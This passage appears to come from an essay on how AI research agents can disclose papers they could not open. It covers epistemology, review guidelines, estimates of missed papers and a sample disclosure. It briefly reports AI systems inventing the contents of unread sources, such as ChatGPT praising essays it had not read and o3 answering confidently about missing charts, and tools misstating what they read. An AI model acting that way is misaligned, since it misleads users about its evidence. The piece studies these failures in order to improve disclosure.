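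Levy (2026) extends Goldberg's idea to expert opinion in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*. Levy argues that people may dismiss an objection to established science if a good objection would have changed experts' minds and the public would have heard about the change. Levy accepts that this doesn't work for obscure topics or fine detail. Most people wouldn't hear about it if scientists redated the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini or slightly revised their estimate of how much carbon dioxide warms the climate. Yet people have good reason to use a research agent for obscure topics and fine detail.

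Levy also concedes that people may not notice whether the coverage they rely on is good or bad. That is hard to fix for the news, but an agent's software can record which pages the agent failed to open, so its developer can show readers some of the gaps in its coverage.

### Evidence that exists but that nobody has read for the report

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne considers evidence that people know exists but don't have. In one example, Sammy reads a dozen articles and a couple of books in graduate school and concludes that free will is compatible with determinism. Years later, she sees several dozen books on the subject in a library, and some of them argue against her view. Ballantyne argues that this should make her less sure, because the unread books may well contain something that undermines her belief, and because what she read wasn't a fair sample.

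Without some limit, this argument would undermine almost everything people believe. Few people have read most of the research on smoking, but they can still be confident that smoking is linked to lung disease. Unread evidence is a serious problem only if there is some reason to think it would change the answer. A fair sample also isn't always the most informative, since Sammy would learn more from twelve classic articles chosen by specialists on both sides than from twelve picked at random.

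A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. Suppose a student reads the psychologist B. F. Skinner and becomes a convinced behaviourist, then hears that Noam Chomsky attacked behaviourism and persuaded some other specialists. The student doesn't know Chomsky's arguments and can't find a flaw in Skinner's, but should still stop treating the question as settled, because competent people think the evidence the student hasn't read counts against behaviourism.

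Goldberg (2024), in *Unpossessed evidence revisited*, argues that there are only two consistent positions on unread evidence. Either it has no bearing on what a person knows, or it takes away their justification. The second position gives weight to what others expect a person to have checked. On that view, an agent that calls its report a "comprehensive review" takes on more responsibility for unread papers than one that offers a summary of free sources.

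A report that mentions no gaps leaves its reader worse off than the student, who at least knows that Chomsky's criticism exists. The agent may have seen the title and abstract of a similar criticism but been unable to open the paper, so a useful disclosure would include what the unread papers are likely to contain as well as how many there are.

### What reporting guidelines ask for

Human reviewers already disclose some of their failures to get papers. PRISMA 2020, the main reporting guideline for systematic reviews, includes a chart of how many papers remain at each stage. The template, *PRISMA 2020 flow diagram for new systematic reviews*, has one box for "reports sought for retrieval" and another for "reports not retrieved". Each box has room only for a number, so a team can complete the second without naming the papers or explaining why it couldn't get them.

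Under PRISMA, reviewers should give more detail about papers they rejected, citing studies that seemed to qualify and explaining why they excluded them. They should also assess the risk of bias from missing results, but the guideline explains that risk in terms of results that went unreported because of what they showed. It doesn't address published papers that the reviewers couldn't open.

RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis) is guidance that Cochrane and three similar organisations endorsed in 2025. Under this guidance, reviewers remain responsible for their review when they use AI, and should report any use in which the AI makes or suggests judgements. A failed download isn't a judgement, so a team could follow the reporting rule without mentioning failed downloads.

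*PRISMA-LLM* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026), the newest and most detailed proposal, sets out a 16-item checklist and five levels of technical disclosure, from off-the-shelf software to teams of agents. Zabaleta and Lin analysed 888 papers about automating reviews and found that many contained little information about how well the tools worked. Among papers since 2023, 38.0% of those on software products reported no evaluation, compared with 9.3% of those on language models.

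Several PRISMA-LLM items come close to covering failed access. Reviewers should describe whether the system received abstracts or full texts and whether the software cut any of them short. They should report failed extractions and discuss missed records. For a single agent, they should also describe its actions and "failure handling". But no item covers which papers the agent couldn't open, so a team might satisfy the failure-handling item by describing only how often its software retries a failed request. PRISMA-LLM is not an official PRISMA extension, and it has not yet been through a formal consensus process or user testing.

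Zabaleta and Lin's own data show why such an item would help. After screening titles and abstracts, they had 1,819 papers for their collection but retrieved the full text of only 1,012. The other 807, or 44%, dropped out before full-text assessment. The PRISMA-LLM paper gives both counts but no reason for the loss, and doesn't discuss it as a limitation. The separate paper on the collection may do so.

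Jaradeh and Auer address agents' access more directly, recommending alerts when an agent can't reach paywalled content. They suggest that it either stop with an error or flag a "coverage gap" for a person to deal with. These are proposals for developers and don't amount to a reporting standard. In the paper's declaration of AI use, which illustrates current practice, they disclose that they used Deep Research to find related work but don't say whether it failed to open anything.

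### Do agents admit that they couldn't open a source?

An agent can hide failed access by inventing the contents of a source or by leaving the source out. *What you see is all there is*, a blog post by a psychology professor who writes as thecognitivepsychologist, recounts a 2025 case of invention. The writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose which of her essays to send to a literary agent. It praised essays it hadn't read, with details that were plausible given their titles or snippets. Guinzburg noticed because she had written the essays, an advantage someone researching an unfamiliar subject lacks.

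One anecdote can't show how often this happens, but OpenAI measured a similar failure when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It removed the charts from questions about charts. Its older o3 model still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. This suggests that developers can greatly reduce made-up answers. However, a missing chart is probably easier to notice than a missing article, because a paywalled page still has a title, an abstract and the publisher's usual layout.

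In the Tow Center's test, ChatGPT rarely signalled doubt when it misidentified an article, but the test doesn't show whether ChatGPT would have reported that a page had failed to load.

An agent's design can leave no place to report what it couldn't read. Weidener and colleagues mention the limits of open-access literature in their paper's abstract, but only as a general warning about their system. For each discovery, the system's reports have sections on background, results, novelty and the tasks that produced the evidence, but none on papers it couldn't read. In its semi-autonomous mode, the system pauses for human input in seven situations, including when findings contradict each other or the user's intent is unclear, but not when it fails to open an important paper.

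This matters most when the system checks whether a finding is new by searching patents, clinical trials and journal articles for earlier reports of it. If it finds none, it is relying on the same reasoning as Victoria, but it can read only open-access papers in full. The body of a closed paper could contain an earlier report of the finding.

### Would readers use a disclosure?

People often ignore what they haven't seen. According to thecognitivepsychologist, experiments by the economist Benjamin Enke (2020) found that for many people, "unobserved signals do not even come to mind". The effect depended on how hard the problem was to solve. This supports telling readers what an agent could not read, because many won't think to ask.

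Other experiments suggest that people can use this information sensibly. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2017) tested whether people read more into an absence the less they expected it, and their judgements did depend on how expected the absence was. A reader who believes that an agent read everything should therefore draw a stronger conclusion from a missing study than one who knows that it read half. Neither set of experiments involved disclosures in research reports, so it is still uncertain whether readers would notice and understand them.

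A notice about missing sources is worth reading only if it changes with what the agent couldn't read. "This report may omit paywalled sources" is true of almost every report by an agent without a library login. If the same sentence appears on a report that missed two minor papers and on one that missed the largest trial, it can't help a reader tell them apart.

A long list of unread papers creates a different problem, because a non-specialist who receives 27 titles probably can't tell which of them matter. Levy similarly argues that in scientific debates, people who can't judge an objection can't judge the experts' reply to it either. An agent can help by listing the few papers most likely to change the answer and putting the rest in an appendix. The reader then has to trust the agent's judgement about papers it hasn't read, but the appendix lets a specialist check its choices.

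It seems reasonable to ask agents to report what they could not read, even though human authors seldom do. Ibrahim and colleagues found that some authors knowingly leave out relevant papers, and 238 of the 888 papers in Zabaleta and Lin's collection reported no limitations of any kind. But an agent's software can record every failed download automatically, whereas a human author would have to keep notes. Readers can also often find out a human author's field and university, which gives them some idea of what the author has read.

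### Known and unknown gaps

An agent can't list papers that its searches never returned, so its disclosure will always be incomplete. A precise count such as "12 papers unread" could mislead readers into thinking that nothing else is missing. The disclosure should separate known gaps (relevant papers that the agent found but didn't read) from unknown ones. For the unknown ones, it can state which indexes, languages and years the agent searched.

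It can also estimate how many papers the searches missed, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. If one search finds *n*<sub>1</sub> relevant papers, a second finds *n*<sub>2</sub>, and *m* appear in both, the total is roughly

*N* ≈ *n*<sub>1</sub> × *n*<sub>2</sub> ÷ *m*

Suppose the searches find 45 and 40 papers, with 25 in both. The agent then has 60 different papers, and the estimated total is 72, so about 12 are missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because the method assumes that being in one index doesn't make a paper more likely to be in the other. It usually does, since most indexes include well-known journals and few include small national ones.

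### A software log and the model's own account

An agent may also misreport its known gaps. A language model that writes a report after opening hundreds of pages can misstate which ones it read. In the Spanish-plume test, for example, Gemini reported finding more articles than it named. A log written by the fetching software is more reliable because it records the address, time and server response for each request as it happens.

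The log can still list a paywalled or fake page as a success, and it omits papers that the agent never tried to open. The software should therefore also record every relevant paper that the agent decided not to open, and how much text each successful request returned, because a 250-word page is unlikely to be a whole article.

In the best disclosure, the software would supply the counts and the model would explain which unread papers matter. The software could then check each citation against the log and label it "abstract only" if the agent never received the full text. Jaradeh and Auer's proposed audit trail would make this easier, because it links every statement in a report to a search query, a permanent identifier for the source and the agent's reasoning for including it.

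### Three forms of disclosure

| Form | Example | What the reader learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | "This report may omit paywalled sources." | Gaps are possible | The same for good and bad coverage |
| Counts by reason | "27 of 60 papers not read in full: 18 paywalled, 6 blocked, 3 failed downloads." | How large the gap is, and whether a library login might help | Doesn't show whether the missing papers matter |
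| List with likely bearing | "The largest trial is unread and could change the estimated benefit." | Which papers to get first, and why | Relies on the model's judgement of papers it hasn't read |

Counts are the most useful minimum, since software can produce them easily and they take up one line. A short list is worth adding when a few papers could change the answer. A reader with library access could then download three PDFs and ask the agent to revise its report, which is much more practical than finding all 27.

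The sample below is for an invented review of whether app-based therapy helps adults with insomnia. The agent found 60 relevant papers. It read 33 in full and only the abstracts of 15, and did not read the other 12.

> This review found 60 relevant papers. The agent read 33 in full, only the abstracts of 15, and only the titles and catalogue records of the other 12, whose findings are unknown. Of the 27 papers it didn't read in full, 18 were behind paywalls, 6 were on websites that refused its requests, and 3 had dead links or failed downloads. The attached software log lists all 27. Better sleep was the main finding in 26 of the 33 full papers and 10 of the 15 abstracts. Three of the papers the agent couldn't read in full could change the answer. The first is a paywalled 2021 trial with no available abstract and 1,400 participants, more than any trial the agent read in full. The second is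 a 2023 trial that compared the therapy with a convincing sham app. Its abstract reports no difference, but the agent couldn't check the results. The third is a 2024 guideline from a national sleep society, which the agent couldn't read because the website refused its request. The agent searched two indexes, which cover few Chinese or Japanese journals, and the overlap between the searches suggests that at least 12 more relevant papers exist. Most of the papers found report a benefit, but its size is uncertain, and the agent has no direct evidence of whether specialists agree.

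The full notice suits a long report, but one sentence would be enough for a short chat answer: "I read 33 of 60 relevant papers in full, and the largest trial isn't among them."

### When to lower confidence

Unread papers affect some claims more than others. If the agent has read a trial in full and writes that it had 300 participants, the 27 unread papers make no difference. But if the agent writes that no study has found side effects, any one of those papers could prove the claim wrong. It should instead make a narrower claim, such as "none of the 33 papers read in full reports side effects".

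The agent can test whether the unread papers could reverse a claim about what most studies found. In the sample, 36 of the 60 papers report a benefit according to their full text or abstract. Even if none of the 12 unread papers does, that is still 60%, so the agent can say that most of the papers it found report a benefit, provided that no more than five of the ten favourable abstracts are misleading. But if the 12 papers that the searches missed also found no benefit, the share would be 36 of 72, or exactly half. The agent should therefore write "most studies that this search found" rather than "most studies".

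An agent should be more cautious about the size of an effect than about its direction. One large trial can carry as much weight in an average as many small ones, so the agent should give a wider range, or no overall figure, when it could not read the largest trial. It should also lower its confidence when the unread papers share a feature that could affect their results, such as an older version of the treatment or a different group of patients. If the unread papers are minor and their abstracts agree with the rest, a small adjustment is enough.

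A claim of expert consensus needs evidence about what experts think, which a majority of papers doesn't provide. The agent should withhold the claim if it couldn't open the relevant guideline or survey, or if it knows of a criticism by respected specialists that it hasn't read, such as Chomsky's criticism of Skinner. It can still report, for example, that 26 of 33 papers found a benefit and that a recent guideline exists but it couldn't open it.

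These rules would not stop an agent from exaggerating agreement among papers it has read, as all three tools did in the Spanish-plume synthesis. A disclosure at the end of such a report could make it seem more careful than it is. The agent should therefore state the limits in the sentences that make the claims, so that readers who skip the disclosure still see them.
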